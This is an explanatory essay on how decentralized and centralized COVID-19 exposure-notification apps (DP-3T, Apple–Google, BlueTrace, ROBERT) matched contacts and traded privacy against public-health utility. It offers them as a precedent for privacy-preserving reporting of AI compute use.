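# Decentralized COVID-19 exposure-notification apps as a precedent for privacy-preserving compute reporting

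## Contact tracing and the choice between two designs

Contact tracing means finding people who were near someone infected and warning them, so that they can test or quarantine before they infect others. In the spring of 2020, as COVID-19 spread faster than health workers could trace it, governments began to build phone apps to do part of this work. The apps offered exposure notification, which automatically warned users that they had been near someone who later tested positive. People disagreed about where to match contacts. Some wanted phones to send their contact records to a central server, while others wanted each phone to do its own matching so that no authority would hold a record of who had met whom. Most of Europe, and the US states that built apps, chose the second design.

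### Tracing by hand

Health services have traced contacts for decades, mostly by interview. A trained worker asks a patient where they have been and whom they saw, then calls those people. According to *Chapter 7* of an independent report that the UK government published on its pandemic response, British services routinely trace contacts for many sexually transmitted infections, and British staff helped trace Ebola contacts in Sierra Leone in 2014. In *Covid Contact tracing apps are a complicated mess*, the campaign group Privacy International called the method necessarily intrusive because the notes concern identifiable people, but pointed out that tracers learn only what a patient remembers and agrees to share.

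COVID-19 created far more work than this system could handle. *SAGE 8 minutes* (2020), the record of an 18 February meeting of the UK government's scientific advisory group, states that Public Health England, the agency then responsible for tracing, could cope with five new cases a week, which meant isolating 800 contacts, or 160 per case. Modelling suggested that it might be able to increase this to 50 cases and 8,000 contacts, but the agency's operational staff had not yet tested that assumption. The advisers expected tracing to stop being useful once the virus was spreading steadily within the country. Two days later they called the agency's plans for discontinuing it "sensible", according to ITV News' *Widespread contact tracing of coronavirus patients was stopped* (2020). By March the UK appeared to have abandoned contact tracing as a strategy.

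Tests were also scarce, and contact tracing can't start without a confirmed case. The UK had a reliable test in January 2020 but lacked the coordinated laboratory capacity to use it widely, and by March it had halted widespread community testing, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a news account of the official inquiry's November 2026 report on testing and tracing.

Tracers also had little time. According to estimates at the time, about half of all transmission happened in the two or three days before the infected person felt ill. By the time a laboratory had confirmed a case and someone had finished the interview, the patient's contacts could already be passing the virus on. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020), the white paper for one of the two app designs, gave two reasons why interviews alone would not be enough. Interviews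 require many trained people, whom a health service cannot hire quickly. Even a long interview also yields an incomplete list, because patients forget some of the people they met over two weeks and never knew the names of others, such as the passengers beside them on a bus.

Phones seemed to offer a solution to these problems. Most adults carry one all day, and most modern phones have Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio that sends small messages over a few metres and uses little battery. If phones recorded which other phones had been nearby, an app could warn every contact at once, including strangers on a bus, without an interviewer. Nobody knew whether this would work in practice. Privacy International said so while governments were still building the apps, and warned that the results might be too noisy to be useful. Troncoso and colleagues presented their system as a complement to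 human tracers and explicitly ruled out using it to replace them.

### One infected person and two contacts

Both designs begin the same way. Each phone broadcasts a random-looking code, called an ephemeral identifier, and replaces it regularly so that nobody can track the phone by its code. It also stores the codes it receives from nearby phones. Suppose Anna has lunch with her friend Ben and then sits beside a stranger, Carla, on a bus. All three have the app. Anna's phone now holds codes from Ben's and Carla's phones, and theirs hold codes from hers. A few days later, Anna tests positive and a health authority authorizes her to report the result in the app.

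In the centralized design, a server run by an authority issues all these codes and keeps a list of which code belongs to which user. Anna's phone sends the server the codes it received from Ben's and Carla's phones. The server looks up the codes and sends Ben and Carla a warning. Whoever runs the server can see that Anna's account was near Ben's and Carla's, and how often.

In the decentralized design, each phone generates its own codes and the server has no list of users. When Anna reports a positive test, her phone sends the server the codes it *broadcast*. Every phone with the app regularly downloads the codes of people who have reported a positive test and compares them with the codes it has received from nearby phones. Ben's and Carla's phones each find a match and warn them. The server's operator knows that someone infected has uploaded codes, but learns nothing about Ben or Carla,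 because their phones only downloaded the same file as every other phone.

The two designs expose data to different people, according to *Contact Tracing* (Schneidewind, 2020), an explainer written for the Vienna technical university TU Wien. With a central server, the operator can link all the codes of any user, infected or healthy, while ordinary users learn only that they are at risk. Without one, the operator has no contact records, but the codes of anyone who reports an infection go out to everybody, and a curious user may be able to work out which of them came from the same phone. Schneidewind still judged the decentralized design far better for privacy, because this weakness affects only people who report an infection, and only for a limited period, whereas the operator of a central server can link the codes of everyone who installs the app.

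### The split of April 2020

Separate teams in one consortium first worked on the centralized and decentralized designs. The consortium, Pan-European Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (PEPP-PT), was announced on 1 April 2020 by 130 researchers from eight European countries. Its founder, the German technology entrepreneur Hans-Christian Boos, told Reuters, in *Europe to launch coronavirus contact tracing app initiative* (2020), that it would supply a "backbone" for the digital fight against the virus. PEPP-PT planned to offer countries shared components for building their own apps, rather than a single European app. The national apps were meant to work with one another across borders, so that a French phone could still detect a German one.

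The decentralized team, led from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, called its protocol Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing, or DP-3T. It published the first version of its white paper on 3 April and revised it publicly in response to criticisms filed on GitHub. The rest of PEPP-PT worked less publicly, which did as much to break up the partnership as the disagreement over architecture. According to Schneidewind, the DP-3T researchers felt that the consortium was pushing the centralized approach without a clear rationale and was no longer striving for transparency. On 16 April, Michael Veale of University College London, a member of the DP-3T team, called PEPP-PT "a Trojan horse" on Twitter. Experts from EPFL and from KU Leuven in Belgium left the project within days.

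Meyer (2020) reported both sides of the dispute in *Controversy around privacy splits Europe's push to build COVID-19 contact-tracing apps*. At a press conference on 17 April, Boos said that PEPP-PT still liked the DP-3T protocol but also liked a "semi-centralized" version, and that countries needed to be able to choose. The consortium claimed that it already had seven governments as users and 40 more waiting. Veale objected that a central server that issues everyone's codes could be made to issue special ones, which would tag particular people for the police without their noticing. He argued that PEPP-PT's design was safe only as long as the people running the server meant well.

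Germany, France and the UK leaned towards a central server because they thought it would help them follow the spread of the epidemic, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Germany's epic corona-tracing debate*. Privacy International, a critic of state databases, added an argument based on the shortage of tests. Where few people can get a test, an app has to rely on what users report about their own health, and a central server can weigh those reports, decide whom to warn and change the rule as evidence comes in. In Privacy International's view, a decentralized app depends on widespread testing. This was a serious point in March and April 2020, but the decentralized protocol does not itself require testing. Troncoso and colleagues noted that a country could run their system on self-reports, but strongly advised against it because people could then send false alarms.

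More than 300 scientists and researchers from over 25 countries signed the *Joint Statement on Contact Tracing* (2020), which was dated 19 April and issued the next day. It did not name PEPP-PT, but many of the DP-3T researchers had signed it. The signatories accepted that apps might help, but called their effectiveness "controversial". They preferred Bluetooth to satellite positioning, which is too inaccurate to identify contacts and gathers people's movements in one place. They objected mainly to systems that would let someone reconstruct the social graph, the record of who has been in contact with whom. A state, company or hacker who obtained it could spy on people's offline lives, so the signatories urged governments to reject such systems "without further discussion".

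They also set out four principles. An app should serve only to contain COVID-19 and should be technically unable to handle more data than that purpose requires. Its protocols and code should be open to public analysis, including any parts that companies supply. When a function can be built in several ways, developers should choose the most private one unless another is necessary to make the app more effective, in which case they should justify the exception and give it an end date. Use should be voluntary, and the authorities should be able to switch the system off and delete its data after the crisis.

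Both camps thought an app needed public trust to succeed. Christophe Fraser, an Oxford epidemiologist in PEPP-PT, said at the 17 April press conference that at least 60% of a population would have to install one for it to work as intended. Veale replied that only "maximal trust" could get that many people to do so voluntarily. The joint statement's signatories also linked privacy to uptake, and cited the European Parliament, which had demanded three days earlier that all storage be decentralized. None of them had evidence yet that people would install a decentralized app more readily than a centralized one. By the time Germany gave up its preference for a central server on 26 April, Apple and Google had said they would open their phones' Bluetooth functions only to decentralized apps.

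### What the law asked of a design

Three data protection terms recur in this dispute. *Data minimization* means collecting only the data needed for a stated purpose. *Purpose limitation* means using those data only for that purpose. *Function creep*, which the joint statement calls "mission creep", means later using data or a system for purposes other than the original one. Privacy International gave the example of the UK's first app, which kept the same code on a phone for a whole day. The app could therefore have counted how many people a phone's owner met and told the owner that they were not locked down enough. When codes change every fifteen minutes, one companion can leave more than 80 different codes in a day, so the number of codes does not show how many people the owner met.

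DP-3T's legal argument rested on Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. The article requires organisations to process only the personal data needed for each specific purpose. Troncoso and colleagues inferred from this that designers must consider whether a system could technically use and keep less data and still achieve the same effect. They meant their protocol to show that it could. If phones can warn Ben and Carla without sending data about them to a server, the server does not need that data to warn them.

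This argument holds only if the app's sole purpose is to warn people. A government that also wants to study how the virus spreads needs more data, so a good part of the dispute over servers was about what the apps were for. The DP-3T team acknowledged that contact data might be of great value to epidemiologists, and early versions of its white paper included sharing data for research as a secondary aim. The version of 25 May dropped that aim and treated research as something the system was not built to do, like checking that patients stay at home or finding places where infections cluster. The team argued that a crisis was the wrong time to combine untested technology with a new data collection, and that Bluetooth records could not show who had infected whom anyway.

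The DP-3T researchers also wanted the purpose limit to hold without relying on anyone's promise. A law against misuse binds an authority only until someone amends or breaks it. If the server never receives the contact records, its operator cannot use them for anything else, and no court can order the operator to release them. Privacy International warned, however, that a decentralized app can still ask its users to upload intimate details, and that testing and manual tracing would keep producing large files about identifiable people regardless of the app's design.

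Compute reporting raises a similar problem. It requires compute providers, the cloud companies and data-center operators that rent out computing power, or AI developers themselves to tell a government about large uses of AI chips. Only a few of the customers who rent these chips train systems large enough to concern a regulator, but a regulator that collected every customer's records to find them would also see the business of all the others. Health authorities in 2020 were also looking for a few important events, the meetings at which the virus could have passed, among a vast number of private ones. Many of them accepted a system that found those events without giving them a record of everyone's contacts, and ran it nationally.

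## How a phone can find exposures without telling a server

In the decentralized design, Ben's phone has to recognize codes that Anna's phone broadcast days earlier, with the help of a server that only passes on a file. If Anna's phone uploaded every code it had used, every other phone would have to download them all. A phone that changes its 16-byte code every 15 minutes uses 96 codes a day, which comes to 7,680 bytes over five contagious days. On a day when 10,000 people test positive, each phone would have to download about 77 MB. DP-3T's designers avoided this by having each phone compute its codes from a short secret, called a seed, so that an infected user can upload the seed instead. They published three versions of the protocol, which differ mainly in how many codes depend on one seed. Apple and Google built a closely related protocol into their phones.

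### From a seed to a day's codes

Troncoso and colleagues called their first version the low-cost design. When Anna installs the app, her phone picks a random 32-byte seed. Every day it replaces the seed with a new one:

`SK_t = H(SK_{t-1})`

Here `SK_t` is the seed for day t, and H is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input into an output of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, but nobody has a practical way to recover the input from the output. Anyone who has Monday's seed can therefore compute the seeds for every later day, but not for the days before.

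From the day's seed the phone computes all of that day's ephemeral identifiers at once:

`EphID_1 || ... || EphID_n = PRG(PRF(SK_t, "broadcast key"))`

The double bars mean that the identifiers are joined end to end. PRF is a pseudo-random function, which combines the secret seed with a fixed public text, "broadcast key", to produce a result that looks random to anyone without the seed. PRG is a pseudo-random generator, which stretches that result into a much longer string of random-looking bytes. The phone cuts the string into 16-byte identifiers. The white paper suggests well-established components for both functions (HMAC-SHA256 and the AES cipher) because the team wanted a system that did not depend on new breakthroughs in cryptography.

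The phone broadcasts each identifier for L minutes, so it needs n = (24 × 60) / L identifiers a day, or 96 if L = 15. It uses them in random order so that an identifier's place in the list does not reveal the time of day it was broadcast. The phone's Bluetooth address has to change when the identifier does, because a constant address would make the phone as easy to track as a constant identifier would. In *Deploying Decentralized, Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, their account of building five national systems, Troncoso, Bogdanov and colleagues (2022) reported that many devices did not support changing the two together.

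A phone that receives a broadcast stores the identifier, a measurement such as the loss of signal strength, and the date. It does not record the location or keep a lasting record of the time of day. Even someone constantly surrounded by 100 other users for two weeks would collect only about 140,000 identifiers, which take up roughly 5 MB. The phone deletes these records after 14 days, though health authorities could change that period.

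### Anna's upload and Ben's match

Suppose Anna tests positive on a Friday and the health authority estimates that she became contagious on Monday. Once the authority authorizes the upload, her phone sends the server Monday's 32-byte seed and a 2-byte number identifying that day. The phone then deletes the old seed and picks a new random one. If it kept hashing the old seed instead, anyone who had downloaded Monday's seed could also compute Anna's identifiers for the following week and recognize her phone.

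Ben's phone downloads the seed and hashes it four times to get the seeds for Tuesday to Friday. It then generates 96 identifiers for each of the five days, 480 in all, and looks for them among those it has stored. It compares each day's identifiers only with those it received that day, which speeds up the search and makes it harder to cause false alarms by rebroadcasting recorded identifiers. It also ignores any identifier it received after the server published the seed, because by then anyone could have computed and broadcast Anna's identifiers. For this check, the phone briefly keeps more exact times, then reduces them to dates once it has processed the download. If Ben and Anna had lunch together for 45 minutes, his phone will find three or four of her identifiers and send nothing back to the server.

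At 34 bytes per patient, each phone downloads about 340 kB for 10,000 new cases. The phone computes some 4.8 million identifiers from that file and does all the matching itself, without the server. Since everyone gets the same file, an ordinary content delivery network, the kind of service that distributes popular web pages, can supply it to a whole country.

### Paying for more privacy with bandwidth

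The low-cost design gets this small download by tying all of Anna's identifiers from Monday onwards to one published seed. Someone who had recorded codes in several places could see which ones came from the same phone. The second version, which the team called unlinkable, removes that connection. The phone picks a new random 32-byte seed for every 15-minute period, or epoch, and computes a single identifier from it:

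`EphID_i = LEFTMOST128(H(seed_i))`

To make the identifier for epoch i, `EphID_i`, the phone hashes that epoch's seed and keeps the first 128 bits. The seeds are independent, so nobody can derive one identifier from another. A receiving phone stores `H(EphID_i || i)`, a hash of the identifier and the epoch number, instead of the identifier itself.

After a positive test, Anna can choose periods to leave out, such as Monday morning or Friday night, and her phone uploads the seeds and epoch numbers for the rest. It uploads seeds rather than identifiers so that nobody can pick up a stranger's identifier and report it as their own. The server recomputes the hashes that nearby phones would have stored and puts them into a Cuckoo filter, a compact table of short fingerprints. Ben's phone can test whether a hash it already has is in the filter, but it cannot list Anna's identifiers. Because the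 epoch number is part of the hash, an identifier that someone records and rebroadcasts in a later epoch does not match. The filter can occasionally give a false match, so the team planned to make it large enough to produce only one for every million users over five years.

Five contagious days produce 480 entries, which take up 2,880 bytes in the filter, about 85 times as much as an upload in the low-cost version. The unlinkable version also relies partly on the server to protect privacy. Other users see only the filter, but the server receives Anna's seeds, and a dishonest operator could use upload times to work out which seeds came from the same person. The team suggested anonymous communication as a remedy.

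The third version, the hybrid, is a compromise. The phone picks a random 16-byte seed for each window of two or four hours and computes the window's identifiers from it, much as the low-cost design does. Others can link Anna's identifiers within a window but not between windows. She can leave any window out of her upload, and her phone automatically omits those in which it detected no close contact. A full upload is 480 bytes with four-hour windows and 960 with two-hour ones. Skipping eight hours a day reduces these to 320 and 640.

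Troncoso and colleagues calculated how much data each phone would have downloaded on Spain's worst day up to then, when it had 9,181 new cases. The low-cost design would have required 0.28 MB, the four-hour hybrid 4.2 MB and the unlinkable design 25 MB. They expected large EU countries to stay below about 2,000 new cases a day, because governments would restrict contact if infections rose further. The choice of design depends heavily on that forecast, since at 100,000 new cases a day each phone would have to download 288 MB daily with the unlinkable design but only 3.4 MB with the low-cost one.

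### The Apple–Google version

Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) describes the scheme that most decentralized apps ended up using. Once a day, each phone generates a random 16-byte key, the temporary exposure key (TEK). It then takes two steps to produce an identifier, which the specification calls a rolling proximity identifier (RPI). Leaving out some padding, they are:

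`RPIK = HKDF(TEK, "EN-RPIK")`

`RPI = AES128(RPIK, "EN-RPI" || interval number)`

HKDF is a standard function for deriving one key from another, and AES128 is a standard cipher. The interval number is how many ten-minute periods have passed since the start of 1970. So the phone encrypts the current time with a key that nobody else has and broadcasts the result.

According to Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification* (2020), the identifier and the Bluetooth address change together, after a random interval of 10 to 20 minutes. The phone broadcasts about four times a second but may scan for other phones only once every five minutes, to save power. Each broadcast also includes four encrypted bytes, one of which gives the transmission strength. A receiving phone can decrypt these bytes only if the sending phone's user later tests positive and releases the key.

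Anna's phone would then upload up to 14 of its daily keys, covering the days when she could have infected someone. Ben's phone computes 144 identifiers from each key, one for every ten-minute interval of the day. It accepts a match only if it received the identifier within two hours of when Anna's phone was due to broadcast it, which is stricter than the low-cost design's date check.

The main difference from the low-cost design is that no daily key depends on the one before. Apple and Google's first draft, the *Contact Tracing Cryptography Specification*, derived the daily keys from a single lasting secret, but the revision of 23 April 2020 replaced them with independent random keys. Publishing Monday's key therefore doesn't reveal Tuesday's identifiers. Troncoso and colleagues described the result as their hybrid design with a day-long window, and thought it improved less on the low-cost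 design than shorter windows would. On its project page, DP-3T welcomed the companies' endorsement but urged them to adopt its later privacy improvements and allow an outside audit of their code.

The table compares the four schemes for a patient with five contagious days. The Apple–Google row counts a 16-byte key and a 4-byte starting time for each day, but not file overhead.

| Scheme | Download per patient | Download for 10,000 new cases | How long others can link a patient's codes |
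| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DP-3T low-cost | 34 bytes | 0.34 MB | From the first contagious day until the upload |
| Apple–Google | 100 bytes | 1 MB | One day |
| DP-3T hybrid | 480–960 bytes | 4.8–9.6 MB | Two to four hours |
| DP-3T unlinkable | 2,880 bytes | 28.8 MB | One epoch, if the server is honest |

### From signal strength to a warning

A match shows only that two phones were within radio range. To decide whether to warn Ben, his phone has to estimate how close he was to Anna and for how long. It starts from the attenuation, which is the signal strength her phone sent minus the strength his phone received. Each additional 10 decibels (dB) of attenuation means the signal arrived ten times weaker. Distance weakens a signal, but so do bodies, bags and walls.

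The first version of the Apple–Google framework scored each encounter by multiplying four numbers. Apple's *Exposure Risk Value Calculation in ExposureNotification Version 1* lists them as levels from 0 to 8 for the infected person's transmission risk, the duration, the days since the encounter and the signal attenuation. Health authorities chose the level for each range of values. Epidemiologists in Switzerland, Spain, Portugal and Estonia wanted to add up a user's exposure over a day, which this version could not do. According to Troncoso, Bogdanov and colleagues, those countries' apps had to query the phone's operating system several times, which delayed warnings by up to eight hours until an update fixed this.

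The later version counts weighted minutes. As Murphy, Kumar and Serghiou (2021) explain in *Risk score learning for COVID-19 contact tracing apps*, it sorts the time that two phones spent near each other into four ranges of attenuation, called buckets, and gives each bucket a weight:

`risk = (minutes in bucket 1 × weight 1 + ... + minutes in bucket 4 × weight 4) × infectiousness weight`

The infectiousness weight depends on when the infected person's symptoms began. Apple and Google thought sending out the exact number of days was a security risk, so the framework reduces the number to one of three levels: none, standard or high. The app adds up the scores from separate encounters and warns the user if the total passes a threshold set by the health authority.

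*Modeling Probability of Alert of Bluetooth Low Energy-Based Automatic Exposure Notifications* (Gettliffe, 2022) reproduces two sets of weights that an expert workshop proposed for US health authorities in November 2020. The "Narrower Net" was meant to cause fewer false alarms and the "Wider Net" to miss fewer exposures. Suppose Carla sat near Anna on the bus for 20 minutes, at an attenuation of 66 dB. The Narrower Net counts time between 63 and 70 dB at 40%, which gives Carla 8 weighted minutes. The Wider Net counts all time between 55 and 70 dB in full, which gives her 20. If the threshold is 15 minutes and Anna's infectiousness weight is 1, Carla gets a warning under the Wider Net but not under the Narrower Net.

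Countries made this choice differently. The German app discarded encounters that totalled less than 10 minutes and those with an average attenuation above 73 dB, which *CWA Risk Assessment* equates to about 8 metres with nothing in the way. The Swiss settings were meant to catch people who had spent 15 minutes within 1.5 metres of a patient, according to *Early evidence of effectiveness of digital contact tracing for SARS-CoV-2 in Switzerland*. At the first threshold of 50 dB, 67% of the measurements counted as close came from within 1.5 metres, but the rule caught only 36% of all measurements from that range, according to a public wiki's summary of DP-3T's report *SwissCovid Exposure Score Calculation* (2020). In July the Swiss raised the threshold to 53 dB to miss fewer.

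The app for England and Wales first converted signal strength into an estimated distance. The NHS's *Risk-scoring algorithm* (2020) explains that the app counted time within one metre in full and divided time further away by the square of the distance, so a minute at two metres counted as a quarter of a minute. The threshold was based on the rule that human tracers used, 15 minutes within two metres. In 2021, the app warned users after nearly 17 minutes at two metres from someone of standard infectiousness, a score of 1.11 on a scale where 15 minutes of the same exposure scores 1.

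Strangers on a bus, like Carla, were among the contacts for whom governments most wanted an app. *Measurement-Based Evaluation Of Google/Apple Exposure Notification API For Proximity Detection* (Leith and Farrell, 2020) reports a June 2020 test in which five volunteers carried identical phones on a Dublin commuter bus. The test recorded 60 pairs of phone positions, all within two metres for at least 15 minutes. The Swiss rule would have triggered no warnings. A simpler rule caught at most 5% of the pairs, or 8% if 10 minutes was enough. In the aisle, attenuation was about 75 dB at both 1.5 and 3.5 metres, probably because the signal was bouncing off the metal walls. Giving the same two phones to different people could change the reading by 10 dB in either direction, more than the width of either of the Narrower Net's two middle buckets.

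This was a small test, with one model of phone and early settings. *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger study of warnings that the app for England and Wales sent between April 2021 and February 2022. It compared the app's scores for exposure windows of up to 30 minutes with the positive tests that users later reported. The estimated probability of infection in a window rose almost exactly in proportion to its score, by 0.3 percentage points for each unit, so the app was good at ranking the exposures it reported. But the data include only people whom the app had warned, so they cannot show how many people like Carla it missed. Total duration predicted infection better than the highest score in any single window, which the app used to decide whom to warn.

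### What reaches the server

In the low-cost design, the server's operator receives a random-looking seed and a date for each person who reports an infection. The operator can also count the uploads and see when they arrive. In the basic protocol, it cannot tell whether Anna met anyone, whom she met, where, or for how long. It also cannot tell whose phones showed a warning, and it receives no codes from users who never report a positive test. A health authority learns about Ben only if he gets in touch after his warning. Some apps added separate reporting. The app for England and Wales sent anonymous exposure measurements to a server whenever it warned someone, and Ferretti and colleagues got their data from these reports.

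The server's operator also cannot mark a particular user as exposed, since a phone shows a warning only if it has received matching codes over Bluetooth. The operator could, however, leave real seeds out of the file or add false ones. Troncoso and colleagues therefore assumed that the server would be available and pass on the file correctly, but did not rely on it to protect anyone's privacy.

That protection has an important gap. When Anna's phone uploads its seed, the server also sees its internet address, which an operator might be able to link to her name through her internet provider. The white paper recommends that the operator not log these addresses, and Google's cryptography specification requires the operator to discard such data once it has added the keys to the day's list, but an operator could break either rule. DP-3T also had all phones send dummy uploads at times, so that someone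 else watching the network could not tell from an upload alone that its sender was ill.

### What DP-3T left out, and how the systems ended

DP-3T was designed so that it could not do some things governments might have wanted, such as tracking people after a positive test or checking that they stayed at home. The team assumed that patients would act responsibly, and argued that catching the few who didn't would not justify the loss of privacy for everyone else. The system therefore made no attempt to find people a patient met after the diagnosis.

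The system also didn't map where infections were clustering. That would have required location data, which the team considered highly sensitive and very hard to publish without exposing individuals. This was a real loss for health authorities, because an app that doesn't record where people met can't help them identify a crowded bar or workplace. The team had also dropped its early plan to share data for research, and warned that adding such data would invalidate the existing privacy analysis.

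The designers also promised "graceful dismantling" at the end of the epidemic. Patients would stop uploading seeds, people would stop using the app, and the remaining data would disappear from phones and servers within 14 days. Google's model software for the key server, *Exposure Notifications Server*, periodically deletes old keys, by default after 14 days.

Institutions decided when to switch the systems off. Most European countries suspended their apps in the first half of 2022, along with their wider testing and tracing programmes. In the United States, most states' systems shut down on 11 May 2023, when the federal public health emergency expired, according to Powers's report for the Association of Public Health Laboratories, which hosted the national servers. Apple and Google then turned off the underlying function in their phones. From 18 September 2023 it no longer warned users of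 the American app Wehealth, according to Halai's *Google & Apple have shut down Exposure Notifications*. Cases were rising at the time, and Wehealth told its users that it did not know the companies' reasons and had "no choice or say in this matter".

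## How central matching works and what it gives an authority

DP-3T's designers kept contact records off the server and accepted that health authorities would learn less. Singapore and France wanted a server that could do more. Singapore released its app, TraceTogether, on 20 March 2020, two weeks before the first DP-3T white paper, and built it on a protocol called BlueTrace. France launched StopCovid on 2 June with a protocol called ROBERT, which researchers at the French institute Inria and Germany's Fraunhofer AISEC had proposed to PEPP-PT. In both systems the server can link any code to a user's account. BlueTrace's server also has the user's phone number, whereas ROBERT's is not supposed to be able to identify the user.

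### BlueTrace

When Anna installs TraceTogether, she registers her phone number with the government's server, which gives her a lasting user ID. The server also makes her ephemeral identifiers, called TempIDs. According to Trieu and colleagues (2020), in *Epione*, each one consists of the user ID and the start and end of the period in which the code is valid, encrypted together:

`TempID = ENC(K, user ID || start time || end time)`

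ENC is the AES cipher and K is a key that only the government has. The server doesn't need to store the codes it issues, since it can decrypt any of them to get the user ID. Each code lasts about 15 minutes. Anna's phone downloads a batch in advance so it doesn't run out while offline.

At lunch, Anna's and Ben's phones exchange messages. According to *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (Ahmed, Michelin and colleagues, 2020), each message contains the sender's current code, phone model and transmission strength. Each phone records the exchange in a log and deletes the entry after 25 days. The log stays on the phone unless the phone's owner tests positive.

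When Anna tests positive, a health official gives her a PIN and her phone uploads the log. Installing the app was voluntary at first, but under Singapore's Infectious Diseases Act, patients could not withhold the log. The server decrypts the codes, checks that Anna's phone received each one while it was valid, and looks up Ben's and Carla's phone numbers. A contact tracer then decides whom to call, and can ask Ben about things Bluetooth readings can't show, such as whether he and Anna ate outdoors.

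### ROBERT

ROBERT's designers trusted the authority less. Their specification, *ROBERT*, aims to protect users from one another and from "honest-but-curious" authorities, meaning authorities that follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the data they receive. Anna's app registers without giving a phone number, and the server assigns it a permanent random identifier. The server makes her codes by encrypting that identifier:

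`EBID = ENC(K_S, epoch number || permanent ID)`

*Digital Contact Tracing Service* (2020) explains that the server can use its secret key, K_S, to link any code back to the permanent identifier.

After a positive test, Anna enters a code from the health authority and her phone uploads the identifiers it received from other phones. Morio, Esiyok and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems*, found two kinds of these codes in the French system's source code. By default, a short code expired after 60 minutes and a long one, meant for health professionals, expired after eight days.

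The upload is the first big difference from BlueTrace. Anna's phone does not identify itself, and it sends each identifier separately so that the server cannot tell that they came from the same patient. The server decrypts them and adds the exposures to the risk scores of Ben's and Carla's permanent identifiers. It has no phone number to call, so Ben's phone regularly checks with the server whether his score has passed the threshold. The reply does not include the reason. *Centralized or Decentralized* (Vaudenay, 2020) adds that the server then erases Ben's record and his app has to register again.

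These precautions convinced France's data protection regulator, CNIL, which approved the project on 24 April 2020, days after hundreds of academics had urged governments to reject systems that could reconstruct the social graph. Vaudenay, a cryptographer at EPFL who was not on its DP-3T team, found the contrast confusing even for experts. The two camps differed partly because they were worried about different attackers. Fraunhofer AISEC, which had helped design ROBERT, wrote in *Pandemic Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) that the European protocols assumed "fundamentally different adversary models".

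### What a health authority gains

Singapore kept BlueTrace mostly for the sake of its contact tracers, as the government's technology agency, GovTech, explained in *Two reasons why Singapore is sticking with TraceTogether's protocol* (2020), after Apple and Google had released their framework. Suppose infected people A, B and C come into contact with X, Y and Z. A decentralized app can warn X, Y and Z, but the health ministry can't see which of the infected people each of them met. With BlueTrace, the ministry can see who met whom and when, look for the source of a cluster, and order X, Y or Z to quarantine. GovTech also quoted the hardware developer Andrew Huang, who pointed out that someone infected without symptoms might get repeated warnings from a decentralized app when they were the one infecting their contacts.

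Huang said that BlueTrace could reveal the cause of infections only if enough people took part. Even then, a Bluetooth log shows only that two people were near each other, and a tracer has to infer from symptoms and test dates who infected whom. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (Tang, 2020) still counts the ministry's ability to graph how the virus spread among users as an advantage of TraceTogether. ROBERT gives up most of this ability. If its anonymous uploads work, the server knows that Ben was exposed but not that Anna exposed him.

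According to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act On The Use Of Personal Digital* (2021), a statement on the website of Singapore's digital ministry, TraceTogether and other digital tools cut the average contact-tracing time from four days to less than one and a half. By then, more than 80% of the population had downloaded the app or collected a TraceTogether Token, a small Bluetooth device that did the same job. The other tools included SafeEntry, a national system for checking in to shops and workplaces, so the statement doesn't show how much of this reduction came from central matching.

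A central server also gives the authority more control over warnings. Health authorities set weights and thresholds in the Apple–Google framework too, but only a central server holds everyone's scores. Before changing a threshold, its operator could count how many people would get a warning, and it could raise the threshold when tests or quarantine places ran short.

An authority can also use the data for research, which DP-3T ruled out. Singapore's rules let the government use de-identified and aggregated records for epidemiology and to check whether businesses' safety measures are working.

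### Warnings at the first symptoms

Lucie White and Philippe van Basshuysen, philosophers at Leibniz University Hannover, made a more ambitious case for central matching. In *Privacy versus Public Health* (White and van Basshuysen, 2021), they argued that a lasting identifier on a server would make it possible to warn people before anyone had taken a test.

They first argue that the app could save time by letting Anna report her symptoms at once, since Ben may already be infecting people by the time she gets a test result. But many people with a cough don't have COVID-19, and some people might file false reports on purpose, so the system needs a way to release contacts who were quarantined unnecessarily.

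One remedy is to release Ben after, for example, three days unless Anna confirms her report with a positive test. White and van Basshuysen thought this would fail when tests were scarce or slow, or when users didn't follow up. They preferred to look for clusters. If several of Anna's contacts later report symptoms too, her report was probably right. If few or none do, it was probably a false alarm and the server can release the rest. The server has to follow the same people over time to do this, but it can use permanent pseudonyms instead of names. In a decentralized app, neither the phones nor the server has the data to tell what happens to Anna's contacts as a group.

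The claim about speed and the idea of checking for clusters both come from a 2020 report by Robert Hinch and colleagues for NHSX, the digital unit of England's health service. Its simulations suggested that delaying tracing by even half a day after symptoms began "can make the difference between epidemic control and resurgence". The simulated epidemic was close to the threshold between growth and decline, and the result supports fast warnings in general. White and van Basshuysen cite no trial in which a server sorted true reports from false ones. The UK based its first app on the proposal but abandoned the app's central server in June 2020.

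Sorting genuine cases from false alarms would be hard. Suppose that Anna is infected and has ten contacts with the app, each with a 10% chance of catching the virus from her. The chance that none of them catches it is 35% (0.9^10). If only half of those infected develop symptoms and report them, the chance that the server receives no reports rises to 60%, and it would treat most genuine cases as false alarms. In reality it might do worse, because COVID-19 spread unevenly and many patients infected nobody. Conversely, if each contact has a 2% chance of reporting a cough with some other cause, 18% of false alarms will seem to have at least one confirmation. A server could do better with patients who have many contacts, or by using thousands of past reports to learn which symptoms predict illness among contacts. For an ordinary user with a handful of contacts, the evidence would usually be weak.

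The evidence would also arrive late. Someone infected by Anna typically fell ill about five days afterwards, so the server would have to keep Ben in quarantine for most of a week before his and the others' good health became useful evidence. A test within three days would release him sooner, so checking for clusters is most useful where people can't get tests, as in the spring of 2020.

Their proposal also needs more data than a permanent pseudonym, because the server has to record that Ben and Carla were both contacts of the person who filed a particular report. BlueTrace keeps this information. ROBERT is designed to hide it by sending the identifiers separately, and it erases a user's record after a warning. To check for clusters, a health authority using ROBERT would have to remove some of the protections that make it more private than BlueTrace.

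A decentralized app can also accept reports without tests, though DP-3T's designers advised against it. It could withdraw a warning if its server published a cancellation when Anna's test came back negative. So a country with enough tests could have early warnings without central matching, but a decentralized app could not recognize a false alarm without a test.

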